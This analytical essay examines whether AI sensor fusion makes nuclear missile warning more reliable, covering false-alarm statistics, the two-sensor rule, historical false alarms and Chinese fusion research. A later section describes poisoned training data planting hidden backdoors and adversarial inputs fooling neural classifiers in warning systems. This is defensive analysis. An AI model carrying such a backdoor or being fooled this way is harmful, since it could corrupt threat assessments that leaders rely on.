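The historical record fits the authors' estimate, but it fits a far lower one just as well. They calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent war is enough to reject, with 95 percent confidence, a yearly probability above about 8 percent. A constant risk of 2 percent a year would give a 47 percent chance of getting through the same period without one.

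The assumption that false alarms are independent of one another is also doubtful. In the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the secretary of defense told President Jimmy Carter of three false warnings in about two weeks, all from the same component. If false alarms cluster, a yearly average understates how many could occur in a bad week.

Two of the model's implications matter for AI. One is that reducing false alarms would not reduce the risk proportionally. The estimated chance that officers would pass a false alarm up to the leader is based on how many such alarms officers had already stopped. With fewer alarms, there is less evidence that officers reliably stop them, so the estimated chance goes up. This is partly a product of the statistical method, but leaders could behave in a similar way. In the table, a tenfold cut in false positives makes each remaining alarm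 ten times more likely to be real. If leaders therefore become more willing to act on an alarm, they will lose some of the safety gained from the better system.

The model also implies that the example's prior may be too low. A missile that Russia launched because of a false alarm would be a real attack on the United States. If half of the median estimate applied to Russia, the yearly chance of such an attack would be about 0.45 percent, 45 times the assumed figure, and about 4 percent of American alarms would be real. Each country's false positives therefore make the other country's alarms harder to dismiss.

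### The case that AI makes warning more accurate

Fusion can reduce both misses and false positives because it adds information instead of moving the threshold. In the earlier example, one sensor separated launches from harmless events by 4 standard deviations. Adding an equally good sensor with independent errors increases the separation to about 5.7. With the threshold halfway between the two averages, both error rates fall from 2.3 percent to about 0.23 percent, which is roughly the tenfold improvement in the table. A trained network might do better if it picked up patterns that engineers had missed.

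In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts in nuclear security and technology for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The interviewees frequently mentioned more reliable attack warning as an opportunity, with more sensors and advanced data fusion producing fewer false warnings. They thought that faster analysis of more varied data should also track an adversary's actions more precisely and give a better idea of its intentions. This would improve the prior estimate of how likely an attack is, as well as the alarm itself, because a government that could see that its rival was not preparing for war would have good reason to doubt a sudden report of missiles.

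The report also proposes a "multi-model rule", under which several different AI models would vote before a warning went forward. If three models each gave a false positive once in 10,000 events, and their mistakes were unrelated, two of them would be wrong together about three times in 100 million events. But models trained on the same examples would make many of the same mistakes, so Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, recommends training them on different data.

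Some Chinese authors make a similar case. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report arguing that better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information when nuclear-armed states distrust each other and struggle to guess each other's intentions. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University argued that AI could make early warning more reliable and misjudgment less likely. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, cite Chinese military studies of what causes false alarms in infrared satellites, and a method that reduces false alarms by combining several scans of the area where an object should appear next.

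None of these forecasts and research papers reports a lower false positive rate in a working nuclear warning system. The basic argument is still sound, because extra independent evidence makes it easier to distinguish an attack from a reflection, and software can compare far more of it than a crew can.

A government might not use the improvement to reduce false positives. In the two-sensor example, designers could leave the threshold at 2, which would keep false positives at 2.3 percent and reduce misses to about one in 8,000. A state that worried most about a surprise attack might well prefer this. *Fear of False Negatives* (Saalman 2018) surveyed Chinese technical writing on military AI. Richter and Tom report that the 904 texts in the survey mainly express concern about false negatives, unlike the work of American analysts. China has a reason to worry about missing an attack, since its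 nuclear force is smaller and an attack might destroy much of it.

### Training on attacks that have never happened

A more basic objection is that nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack. Higgins argues that a trained system could therefore fail in a real attack. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward*, a Chinese observer has likewise warned that scarce training data could make AI unreliable in the nuclear domain. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warns in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) that greater reliance on AI may create risks of both false positives and false negatives.

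The shortage affects testing as much as training. To be 95 percent confident that a system detects at least 99 percent of attacks, testers would need data from about 300 attacks with no misses, and they have data from none. Harmless events are available, but showing that the false positive rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 of them with no false alarms. At 1,000 suspicious events a year, that would take 30 years, and showing a rate one-tenth as high would take 300 years.

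Defenders of AI can rightly answer part of this objection by pointing to test flights and space launches. These are real examples of what the sensors must detect, because a rocket's plume looks the same to an infrared satellite whether the rocket carries a warhead, a dummy or a scientific instrument. Hart and Goldwater describe satellites matching new signals against past Soviet launches, so the United States was using such data long before modern AI. Much more of it exists now. Hayes's figure of six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift means that American crews observe thousands of launches a year, and recent wars have added large salvos. Engineers can also replay recorded reflections and other past causes of false alarms.

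This data is strongest for ordinary launches, which rarely cause false alarms. The four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980 had four different causes, and a network trained on the first three might not have recognized the fourth. Two of those causes, the simulated data and the faulty chip, arose in computers and communications equipment, so a better reading of infrared plumes would not have helped. Fusion software might have detected that the sensors themselves showed nothing, but only if its designers had fed it the sensor data separately.

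Simulation can fill some of the remaining gaps, such as an attack with hundreds of missiles, decoys and jamming. Shaw and colleagues accept that the expected gains in warning would require synthetic data, and one of their interviewees stressed how carefully developers would have to validate it. A simulated attack reflects its designers' ideas of what an enemy would do. Messmer (2025) recounts in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted a warning in 1983 partly because he thought the United States would not attack with only five missiles. A network trained only on massive simulated attacks might learn the same rule, which was right in 1983 but would lead the network to dismiss a real attack that began with five missiles. Testing the network on more attacks from the same simulator would not reveal the problem.

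Messmer also points out that crisis data differ from peacetime data. In a crisis, forces disperse, aircraft and submarines change their routines, and an adversary may jam sensors. A false positive rate measured in peacetime may then no longer hold, just when leaders are most inclined to believe an alarm.

The reply about test launches hardly applies to strategic warning. Tests provide data on what an ICBM looks like in flight, but not on how a government behaves in the days before it starts a nuclear war. Historical crises provide many examples of threats, exercises and mobilizations, but none of them ended in a nuclear attack on another nuclear-armed state. A network trained on those records would have many examples of what a false positive looks like and none of the attack it is supposed to predict.

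## Independent confirmation and how fusion can weaken it

Dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule, gives some protection against false positives because whatever misleads one type of sensor is unlikely to mislead the other at the same moment. This protection doesn't require data from a real nuclear attack, which nobody has. Hart and Goldwater called the rule "a fundamental and critical design feature" of American missile warning. How much it protects depends on how independent the two sources are, which can't be determined by counting sensors.

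### What independence requires

Two sources are independent if, when there is no attack, a false report from one makes a false report from the other no more likely. In that case:

**P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong)**

The same must hold for misses during an attack. This is the conditional independence required to multiply likelihood ratios in Bayes' rule. Two independent sources may still agree nearly all the time, since a real launch should appear on both.

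Equipment can be separate at one stage and shared at the next. If a detector on one infrared satellite breaks, a second satellite still works. But because both respond to infrared light, a reflection visible from both orbits could mislead them. A satellite and a radar respond to different physical effects, and sunlight on a cloud doesn't produce a radar echo. But if they send their data through one computer, a fault there can display a missile that neither detected. Guarding against that takes two processing paths, with separate computers and communication lines.

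Two officers' assessments can also share a source of error. If both officers read the same fused picture, they base their opinions on the same evidence. Even with separate feeds, they could misread an ambiguous track in the same way if an intelligence briefing had led both to expect an attack.

As worded, dual phenomenology covers only the physical effects that the sensors detect. A military could follow the rule even if one program processed both sets of data and one officer judged the result.

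### What a shared fault does to the numbers

Suppose that two sources each give a false report once in 1,000 events. If their errors are independent, they will be wrong together once in 1,000,000 events. Now suppose that 1 percent of each source's errors are common-cause errors, which come from a problem that affects both sources, such as a clock fault or a bad software update. In a million events, the shared cause will produce ten joint errors and coincidence will add about one more, so joint errors will be about eleven times as frequent as with full independence. If 10 percent of errors shared a cause, joint errors would be about 100 times as frequent.

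At that point, adding a third source with the same error rate and the same shared fault would reduce the joint errors only from eleven to ten per million, whereas a fully independent third source would reduce them to eleven per billion. Making each sensor more accurate would not help much either, unless it also removed the shared fault.

Testing is unlikely to expose a fault like this. It occurs once in 100,000 events, or once a century for a system that examines 1,000 suspicious events a year.

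The second source is still well worth having, because it cuts errors about 90-fold, from the 1,000 per million expected of a single source to 11 joint errors per million. But if each sensor independently detects 90 percent of attacks, a system that requires both to detect an attack will catch only 81 percent. This gives a government that fears a surprise attack a reason to relax the requirement.

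Double counting is the mistake of treating dependent evidence as independent. In the earlier example, a satellite report raised the odds of an attack from 1:1,000,000 to 1:20,000, and a radar report raised them to 1:200. But if the radar report repeats the satellite's, perhaps because the software copied the satellite's track into the radar record, it would have followed the satellite's report whether or not there was a missile. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, and the correct odds are still 1:20,000. Treating the radar report as independent would overstate them a hundredfold.

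Partial dependence is more likely in practice. Radar operators can use a satellite report to decide where to look, which is called cueing and helps them find real missiles sooner. Suppose the software responds to a satellite report by lowering the radar's detection threshold in that part of the sky. The radar now detects 95 percent of real missiles instead of 90 percent, but it also confirms 10 percent of the satellite's false alarms instead of 0.9 percent. Its likelihood ratio falls from 100 to 9.5, and the two reports together give odds of about 1 to 2,100. Treating the reports as independent would overstate those odds about tenfold.

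A trained neural network can combine satellite and radar reports more accurately than a formula that assumes they are independent, because it can learn from examples that the radar's reports tend to follow the satellite's. But it can learn this only for shared faults that appear in its training data, and the dangerous ones may be too rare to appear.

### Four false alarms

The table shows what happened in four of the best-known false alarms.

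| Alarm | Where the error entered | What other sources showed | How far the response went | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, November 1979 | Test data in NORAD's central computers | Satellites and radars were working and detected nothing | Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off | A comparison with direct sensor data |
| United States, June 1980 | A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment | Sensors detected nothing, and NORAD's own display was clear | Bomber crews started their engines, and one airborne command post took off | The sensor data and NORAD's assessment |
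| Soviet Union, September 1983 | A satellite system mistook sunlight for launches | Ground radars detected nothing | The duty officer judged the alarm false | His judgment, supported by the radars |
| Russia, January 1995 | People misjudged the purpose of a real rocket | Norway had given notice, which did not reach the radar crews | The alarm reached the president | Tracking showed the rocket moving away |

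On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, investigated the alarm and reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that test data had entered the live warning computers. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) disputes this and attributes the alarm to attack-simulation software whose output moved into the live display during a test of the computers. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

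The computers automatically sent the false attack data to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. But Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and ICBMs, and the Pentagon's command center also received some sensor data directly. In a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told President Carter that officers at both places had noticed, in less than 60 seconds, anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. The satellites and radars were operating normally and had detected no launches. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment at eight minutes.

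Accounts conflict on how the nuclear forces responded. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that ICBM crews went on the highest alert and that bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown was writing within two weeks of the alarm and had access to the military's records, though he was defending the system.

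### The faulty chip

The next serious alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on June 3, 1980, when SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. SAC phoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, because in a real attack the bombers would have had only minutes to escape. Later the Pentagon's display showed 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed. According to a fact sheet circulated two days later by Carter's national security adviser (Brzezinski, 1980), the president's airborne command post taxied into position for takeoff. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

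Investigators traced the fault to a chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. To check its lines to the other command posts, NORAD constantly sent them a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The sensors had correctly reported no attack, and the main computers had correctly processed their reports. The data for NORAD's own screens took another route and was not corrupted. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its officers could not see the false attack data that SAC was receiving.

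Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The second and third reasons depended on the fault being random. If the fault had sent every command post the same data showing a realistic attack, only the sensor data would have contradicted it.

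That check was incomplete. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent data directly to all four major command posts, but the radars that tracked ICBMs over the Arctic reported only through NORAD. When SAC's display attributed 2,020 missiles to those northern radars, SAC could check the display against the satellite data but depended on NORAD for the radars' own readings.

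Carter asked whether the two computer systems were connected. Brzezinski replied in *Missile Warning Incident* that they were, but that the connection apparently had not made them behave the same way. He added that nobody yet knew what had triggered the false display.

NORAD reproduced the fault on June 6 by running the system in the same configuration. An automatic safeguard installed after the first alarm failed to stop the false messages, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer, which, according to the US Department of Defense, used completely different hardware and software. GAO counts this second alarm as a threat assessment conference, while the Department of Defense records only the lower-level missile display conference.

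The changes that followed mostly added ways to compare one part of the system with another. New programs checked that each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it, and a new screen showed NORAD's officers what they were sending. Line-check messages no longer looked like attack warnings. SAC's duty officers had been ordered to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. After the changes, under most conditions, they had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first. NORAD also moved software testing to a separate $16 million facility.

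In both years the errors arose in central processing and communications, not in the sensors. Using two physical effects to detect missiles would have given no protection against these errors if every command post had received the satellite and radar data only through NORAD's computers. People caught the errors because some of the data had bypassed those computers. AI fusion software would also process the data centrally. It could compare the separate feeds faster than a duty officer, but if officers no longer received those feeds themselves, they would have no independent data to check against the software's output when it was wrong.

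A secondhand story suggests how much could depend on that comparison. In memoirs quoted by the National Security Archive, former defense secretary Robert Gates wrote that a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles woke Brzezinski. A second call raised the number to 2,200. In a third, one minute before he meant to phone Carter, Brzezinski learned that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates this to November 1979, but the hour, 3 a.m., fits June 3, 1980, better.

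Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, but in 1985 GAO officials told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both views could be right, because a premature reaction might have meant sending up bombers that their commanders could still have recalled.

### When the response creates its own confirmation

After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and raise their own. One official could not assure them that such a chain reaction would not happen, and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

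Separate computers could not have kept the evidence independent if one side's alert had set off the other's. Suppose that Soviet forces had gone on alert because American bombers were starting their engines in response to a false warning. American intelligence would then have reported, correctly, that the Soviet Union was preparing its forces. An officer who didn't know the reason would have taken this as separate confirmation of the original warning. Fusion software could make the same mistake unless it kept a record of what its own side had done and when.

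### Errors closer to the sensor

Direct feeds can still carry errors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two failures in March 1980. On March 5, during a test of a new Pave Paws radar, the radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one and sent the result to NORAD. On March 6, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, which sent test data out as real.

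A general was supervising each test, staff recognized the errors at once, and no forces reacted. But at an operational site, an error so close to the sensor could reach a command post both directly and through NORAD. The two feeds would agree, so an officer comparing them would find nothing wrong. Only a different sensor could reveal the error, and even that check might fail if a test simulated an attack on both sensors. Four months earlier, Brown had assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had eliminated any chance of another incident like November's.

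Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system sent false reports to an early-warning bunker south of Moscow commanded by Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The computer reported one American ICBM launch and then four more. Tension was already high because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. According to the AI Incident Database, the satellite Cosmos 1382 had picked up sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds. Engineers later rewrote the program to filter out such reflections.

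Five reported launches are much stronger evidence than one only if the reports are independent. With the likelihood ratio of 50 from the earlier example, five independent reports would raise the odds of an attack from 1:1,000,000 to about 312:1. But if one satellite was misreading one patch of cloud, the later reports added almost nothing, and the odds stayed close to 1:20,000. Petrov correctly judged the alarm false partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, as Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* recounts, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual.

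The radars could not have confirmed or ruled out an attack immediately, because a missile has to climb above a radar's horizon before the radar can detect it. According to the National Security Archive, the early American radars gave about 15 minutes of warning, and infrared satellites give 25 to 30. Officers may therefore have data from only one type of sensor for the first ten minutes or more of an ICBM attack. A system that must classify an alarm as real or false in those minutes cannot have dual phenomenology, however well its designers have separated the equipment.

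### A real rocket and a missing message

The January 1995 alarm, by contrast, began when scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews correctly detected a rocket, and its early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crews. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, and officers activated the briefcase he would have used to authorize a launch. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was moving away from Russia.

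Confirming the launch with a second type of sensor could not have corrected the mistake, because there really was a rocket. An infrared satellite that detected the plume would have made the false interpretation look better supported. The useful independent evidence was the Norwegian message about the rocket's purpose, but the people who needed it did not have it.

Satellites could also have helped by showing that no missiles were leaving American silos. The strength of that evidence depends on what the satellites can detect. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that Russia's system could detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect single launches. If a satellite detects 90 percent of launches of some type, the absence of a detection divides the odds of such a launch by about ten; if it detects only half, the odds are divided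 by two. The absence of satellite reports would therefore have been good evidence against a massive attack but weak evidence against a single missile, which some planners feared as the start of a larger attack.

### The argument about China

AI fusion is already available as China builds its warning system. Richter and Tom argued in April 2026 that Chinese work on fusion may undermine dual phenomenology before the practice is established. They accept that China has the sensors for dual phenomenology, but are concerned about how the Chinese military will combine the data.

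Richter and Tom start from China's emphasis on speed. China's 2015 defense white paper prioritized early warning and rapid response so that the country's small nuclear force could survive an attack. A 2020 military textbook, *The Science of Military Strategy*, describes rapid response and high alert for land-based missiles as prerequisites for the later development of the force, and contains very little about false alarms. The Rocket Force operates China's land-based missiles, and Richter and Tom also cite recent praise for a director at its equipment research academy who removed security measures that were slowing command and control.

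Richter and Tom's next premise is that Chinese specialists look for technical solutions to false alarms. They found technical studies but few specific proposals for political or procedural safeguards. They also report some contrary evidence. In 2021 an expert writing in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers kept their nuclear forces at higher readiness. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to automate retaliation.

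The most important premise is that a command center must know which sensor produced each detection to apply dual phenomenology. Richter and Tom cite a study by researchers at units linked to the Korla Missile Test Complex in Xinjiang, who tried to make missile detection faster and more automatic by fusing data from several sensors. In studies from 2017 and 2018, military-affiliated researchers fed a missile's measured characteristics from several sensors into AI models that produced one combined output. An officer who received only that output might not be able to tell whether the radar had confirmed the satellite's report or the satellite data had dominated the result.

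Finally, Richter and Tom note that several Chinese analysts are optimistic about AI in warning. If commanders share that optimism, they may see better fusion as a substitute for waiting until two sensors agree. Operators might then act on a single high-confidence assessment when missiles appeared to be on their way.

The article's conclusion is less certain than its opening summary. The summary describes China's posture as likely lacking dual phenomenology safeguards. In the conclusion, Richter and Tom write that the system's secrecy makes it difficult to judge with high confidence whether China has such a requirement. They also acknowledge that fusing data does not by itself mean a country has abandoned the requirement.

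They name three kinds of evidence that would count against their view:

- The fused output only advises or supports decision-makers and is not the basis for nuclear use.
- Separate algorithms assess the data from each type of sensor.
- Chinese leaders or political writers pay more attention to false alarms in strategic warning.

Richter and Tom find few of these indicators in Chinese journals and discussions, but this is weak evidence because a government could easily keep all three secret. Much of what is known about how the United States handled false alarms became public only years later.

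The fusion studies are also weak evidence about launch procedures, because engineers would write such papers whether or not commanders required two sensors to agree. Recognizing missiles with several sensors is also useful for missile defense, where a crew can reasonably act on a combined result that would be inadequate for a nuclear launch. The passages about speed are stronger evidence of China's priorities, but a government can want a fast system and still require two confirmations.

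The mechanism is more convincing than the evidence that China has adopted it, and it also applies to other countries. The US Space Force plans to use its FORGE software to correlate satellite detections with radar tracks in one place. Unlike China, the United States has an established two-sensor rule, which the new software could preserve or weaken.

### Keeping a separate verdict for each sensor

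A designer can reply that fusion and dual phenomenology are compatible, because software can combine all the data into the best available track and also show what the satellite data and the radar data each indicate alone. Richter and Tom's second indicator is much the same. Saltini and colleagues report that the American system already generates an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect a potential threat. Some precautions, however, have begun without that confirmation. In June 1980, bomber crews started their engines although no sensor had detected a missile.

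For this to work, each verdict has to come from one sensor's data before the software merges it with data from other sensors. Estimating afterward how much the radar contributed to a trained network's score is not enough, because that contribution may already depend on the satellite data. The system would need a separate radar program that never receives the satellite data, or at least a record of every cue the radar received.

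The programs also have to differ in their training data and the systems they depend on. If engineers trained both on attacks from the same simulator, both could share its mistaken assumptions. A common clock, software library or update server could make both fail together, and an intruder who took over the update server could change both outputs at once. Running the programs on separate hardware would not remove these shared weaknesses.

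Each verdict needs its own route to the people who use it. If one message carried the satellite verdict, the radar verdict and the fused estimate, a fault like the 1980 chip failure could corrupt all three. The message format must also distinguish "no launch detected" from "sensor not working" and "no data received", because only the first is evidence against an attack. Test data need a label that stays attached through every stage of processing, because without it an exercise could look like an attack.

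The display can cause double counting even when the systems behind it work correctly. Suppose an officer's screen shows three lines reporting a launch, one each for the satellite, the radar and the fused estimate. The fused estimate adds no evidence to the other two. In the earlier example, the satellite and radar reports together give odds of 1 to 200 for an attack. If the officer treats the fused estimate as a third source and applies its likelihood ratio of 5,000 again, the odds become 25 to 1 in favor of an attack. A clear display would show that the fused estimate is calculated from the two reports and would not count it as a confirmation.

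Requiring two separate verdicts sacrifices some of fusion's accuracy, because the system will miss some attacks that raw-data fusion would catch. Designers can limit the loss by using the fused raw data to search for missiles, aim the radars and alert the crews, while still requiring two separate verdicts before the system reports a confirmed attack. Crews would get the earlier notice without mistaking it for confirmation.

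## How errors and deception enter an AI-fused picture

Officers who see a separate verdict for each sensor can tell when two sources disagree, but not which one is wrong or why. The cause matters because an extra sensor will correct some errors and repeat others. Corruption here means any error, accidental or deliberate, in the data, processing or model behind a fused picture. The four main kinds are equipment or software faults, data unlike the training data, contaminated training or reference data, and deliberate deception of the sensors or the model.

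### Faulty equipment and software

A sensor that stays connected and sends wrong data in the right format is harder to catch than one that goes silent, because silence leaves an obvious gap in the data.

Suppose a satellite and two radars are tracking one missile, and a fault shifts the satellite's position estimates by 30 kilometers. The fusion software adds a detection to a track only if it lies within 10 kilometers of the track's predicted position, so it opens a second track for the satellite's detections. The classifier then receives one track with a plume and no radar echo, and another with a radar echo and no plume, so it has less evidence about each. The system may report two launches with moderate confidence instead of one with high confidence.

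With an error of 9 kilometers, the software would match the detections correctly but distort the missile's estimated path. Averaging the three sensors equally would move the estimate by 3 kilometers, while taking the middle value would barely move it, because the two radars agree. A third sensor can therefore correct a fault, but only if the software limits how far one bad source can shift the result. With just one satellite and one radar, there is no majority, so the software needs another test, such as whether each set of positions fits a path that a missile could physically fly.

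Some programs fill gaps by estimating what a missing sensor would have recorded. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Optical-SAR Object Detection under Missing Modalities*, studied this in software that finds objects by combining satellite photographs with radar images. They point out that existing programs give these estimates the same weight as real measurements, even though the estimates contain errors. In missile warning, if software used radar data to estimate what a failed satellite would have seen, the estimate would match the radar even when the radar was wrong.

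Leaving a gap in sensor data may be safer than filling it with unreliable data. In tests of models that combine several sensor types, *Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026) found that partly corrupted data from radio-frequency identification (RFID) sensors could do more harm than having no RFID data.

Engineers can look for such weaknesses by corrupting one input at a time. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) tests models this way on nine datasets, including air pollution and heart rate measurements, by adding realistic sensor faults of increasing severity and measuring how much each model's estimate changes.

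### Unfamiliar events and false confidence

A sensor can also work correctly but record something absent from the model's training data, such as a new missile whose engines burn for an unusually short time. Another example is a large meteor, which moves fast and glows brightly in the infrared.

Most classifiers have to divide 100 percent among the categories they were built with. Suppose these are ICBM, shorter-range missile, space rocket and natural source. The network gives each category a score, and a standard formula called softmax converts the scores into percentages using only the differences between them. If "ICBM" scores 10 and the other three score 4 each, "ICBM" gets 99.3 percent. It gets the same percentage if it scores −4 and the others score −10. An event that resembles nothing in the training data can therefore receive a very high percentage for one category because the others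 fit it even worse.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 1,000 events that it classifies with 99 percent confidence, about 990 classifications should be correct. Engineers check this by grouping past outputs by confidence and counting the mistakes, but a good overall result can hide a bad one for rare events. If the 1,000 events included 10 meteors, and the model got four of them and six of the other 990 events wrong, it would be right 99 percent of the time overall but only 60 percent of the time on meteors. Engineers can't do this check for a type of source that has never appeared before, because there are no past outputs to count.

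If a classifier was trained on equal numbers of missiles and other events, a fusion program that accepts its output of "99 percent missile" will multiply the odds of a missile by 99. If the classifier is right only 60 percent of the time on events of this type, the program should multiply them by 1.5. The error makes the satellite's evidence look 66 times stronger than it is, before the program adds any radar data.

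More sensors would help distinguish a meteor from a missile. A meteor descends while a missile climbs under power, so a few more seconds of tracking should separate them. More sensors would help less with a new type of missile, because their classifiers might have been trained on the same library of older missiles and make the same mistake. Mistaking a new regional missile for an ICBM could make a local launch look like an attack on another continent.

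Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, warns that deep-learning models can confidently detect things that are not there, and might classify harmless signals as missiles or fail to detect real ones. Designers can reduce the danger by adding an "unknown" category for inputs far from the training data, but they must then decide how the fusion software should treat it. If the software counts "unknown" as evidence of an attack, every new natural phenomenon could contribute to a false positive, but if it ignores the category, the system could miss a new weapon.

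### Contaminated training and reference data

Fusion systems use stored data as well as live measurements. Engineers train the classifier on labeled examples, and the matching software compares new detections with catalogs of known satellites and debris. A mistake in the stored data can affect every assessment that depends on it.

Suppose the catalog gives the wrong orbit for a spent rocket body. When a radar detects the object, the software finds nothing in the catalog at that position and treats it as new. If somebody also labeled similar objects as warheads in the training data, the classifier will identify it as a warhead with high confidence. Testing may not reveal the labeling error, because engineers usually set aside part of the same dataset for testing. The test examples would have the same wrong labels, so the wrong answer would count as correct.

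Labeling errors in training data matter most for rare events. Ten wrong labels among 10,000 ordinary launches make little difference, but ten among 20 recordings of an unusual reflection would make half of the examples wrong. A second sensor would correct the mistake only if its classifier had been trained on separately collected and labeled data.

Contamination can also be deliberate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* names poisoned training data and tampered code as risks to NC3. Either could create a backdoor, a hidden flaw that has no effect until a particular input appears. Ordinary tests would probably miss the flaw because they would not include that input, and it could spread unnoticed because large models are opaque.

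### Deliberate deception

An adversary could try to deceive a sensor with decoys or false signals, or try to deceive the model that interprets the sensor's data. Models are a separate target because a change to the input that is too small for a person to notice can sometimes alter a neural network's classification. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), SIPRI describes machine-learning systems as particularly susceptible to attacks on their integrity, which could cause critical errors in threat assessment.

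A false signal must pass several checks. To become a track, it must keep appearing close to where the software predicts. To look like an ICBM, it must also have a plausible brightness, burn time and speed. Most random faults would fail at least one of these checks, as the senseless numbers did in 1980. A deception that passed them all would produce a consistent track and therefore high confidence. Another sensor would expose it unless the adversary could deceive that one too.

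A nuclear-armed state would have little reason to make its rival believe that an attack had begun, because the rival might launch. It would have more reason to hide a real attack, or to cause so many false alarms that officers stopped believing them. A third party that wanted two other countries to fight would have reason to fake an attack. Interference with warning satellites in a conventional war could also corrupt nuclear warning by accident, because the same satellites serve both purposes.

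### What recent experiments found

Most public evidence on how fusion models respond to bad data comes from civilian research. In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) tested a system that detects cars by combining a camera with lidar, which measures distance using laser pulses. They applied 20 types of simulated corruption, each at five levels of severity, while both sensors stayed connected, synchronized and calibrated. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalizes false detections. The system scored 85.9 on clean data and 34.6 in simulated snow. Other disturbances had little effect. For example, the system scored 86.0 with one type of noise in the lidar data.

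Thai and colleagues then trained small add-on modules to correct each sensor's data before the two were combined, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The score in snow rose to 54.7, and the average across all the corruptions rose from 73.7 to 77.0, with no loss on clean data. But the modules had learned from simulated corruption, so the result is weaker evidence about faults that nobody has simulated. Designers can also build a detector to handle bad conditions from the start. One such system, RoboFusion-L, has published scores of 88.0 on clean data and 85.3 in snow. The tests were not identical, but the small drop suggests that fusion does not have to be fragile.

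Fusion can go wrong when images are badly matched, even if both sensors are accurate. *Boundary-Aligned Contribution Routing for Robust Optical–SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that find objects on the ground, using about 112,000 pairs of optical and radar images. Shifting the radar images by 16 pixels, without changing their content, cut a simple model's average precision from 58.2 to 43.2. With three models trained to handle missing images, fusion did worse than the better of the two images alone in 21 to 29 percent of cases.

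A model may also learn to depend on one sensor. One detector in the same study scored 87.4 with both images but 15.5 with only the radar image. Zhang and colleagues improved several models by adding a "router", which learns how much of each sensor's data to let through before the data are mixed. In the three models prepared for missing images, the router cut the share of cases in which fusion did harm to between 13 and 17 percent. In the simple model, it also reduced the radar's contribution as the images moved out of alignment. Zhang and colleagues caution that the router's weights are not calibrated estimates of a sensor's reliability, so an officer who saw a radar weight of 0.8 on a display could not conclude that the radar was 80 percent likely to be right.

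In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared five models on recorded road scenes, disturbing either the camera or the radar but never both. Camera disturbances cut object detection scores by up to about a quarter, and radar disturbances by up to about 8 percent. For models that estimate distance, the worst camera disturbance made the average error more than five times as large, while radar disturbances increased it by at most about 21 percent.

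These results give some support to both sides of the debate. False radar points did little harm because the models usually discarded those that matched nothing in the camera image. But the models relied mainly on the camera, and accurate radar data could not make up for a bad image.

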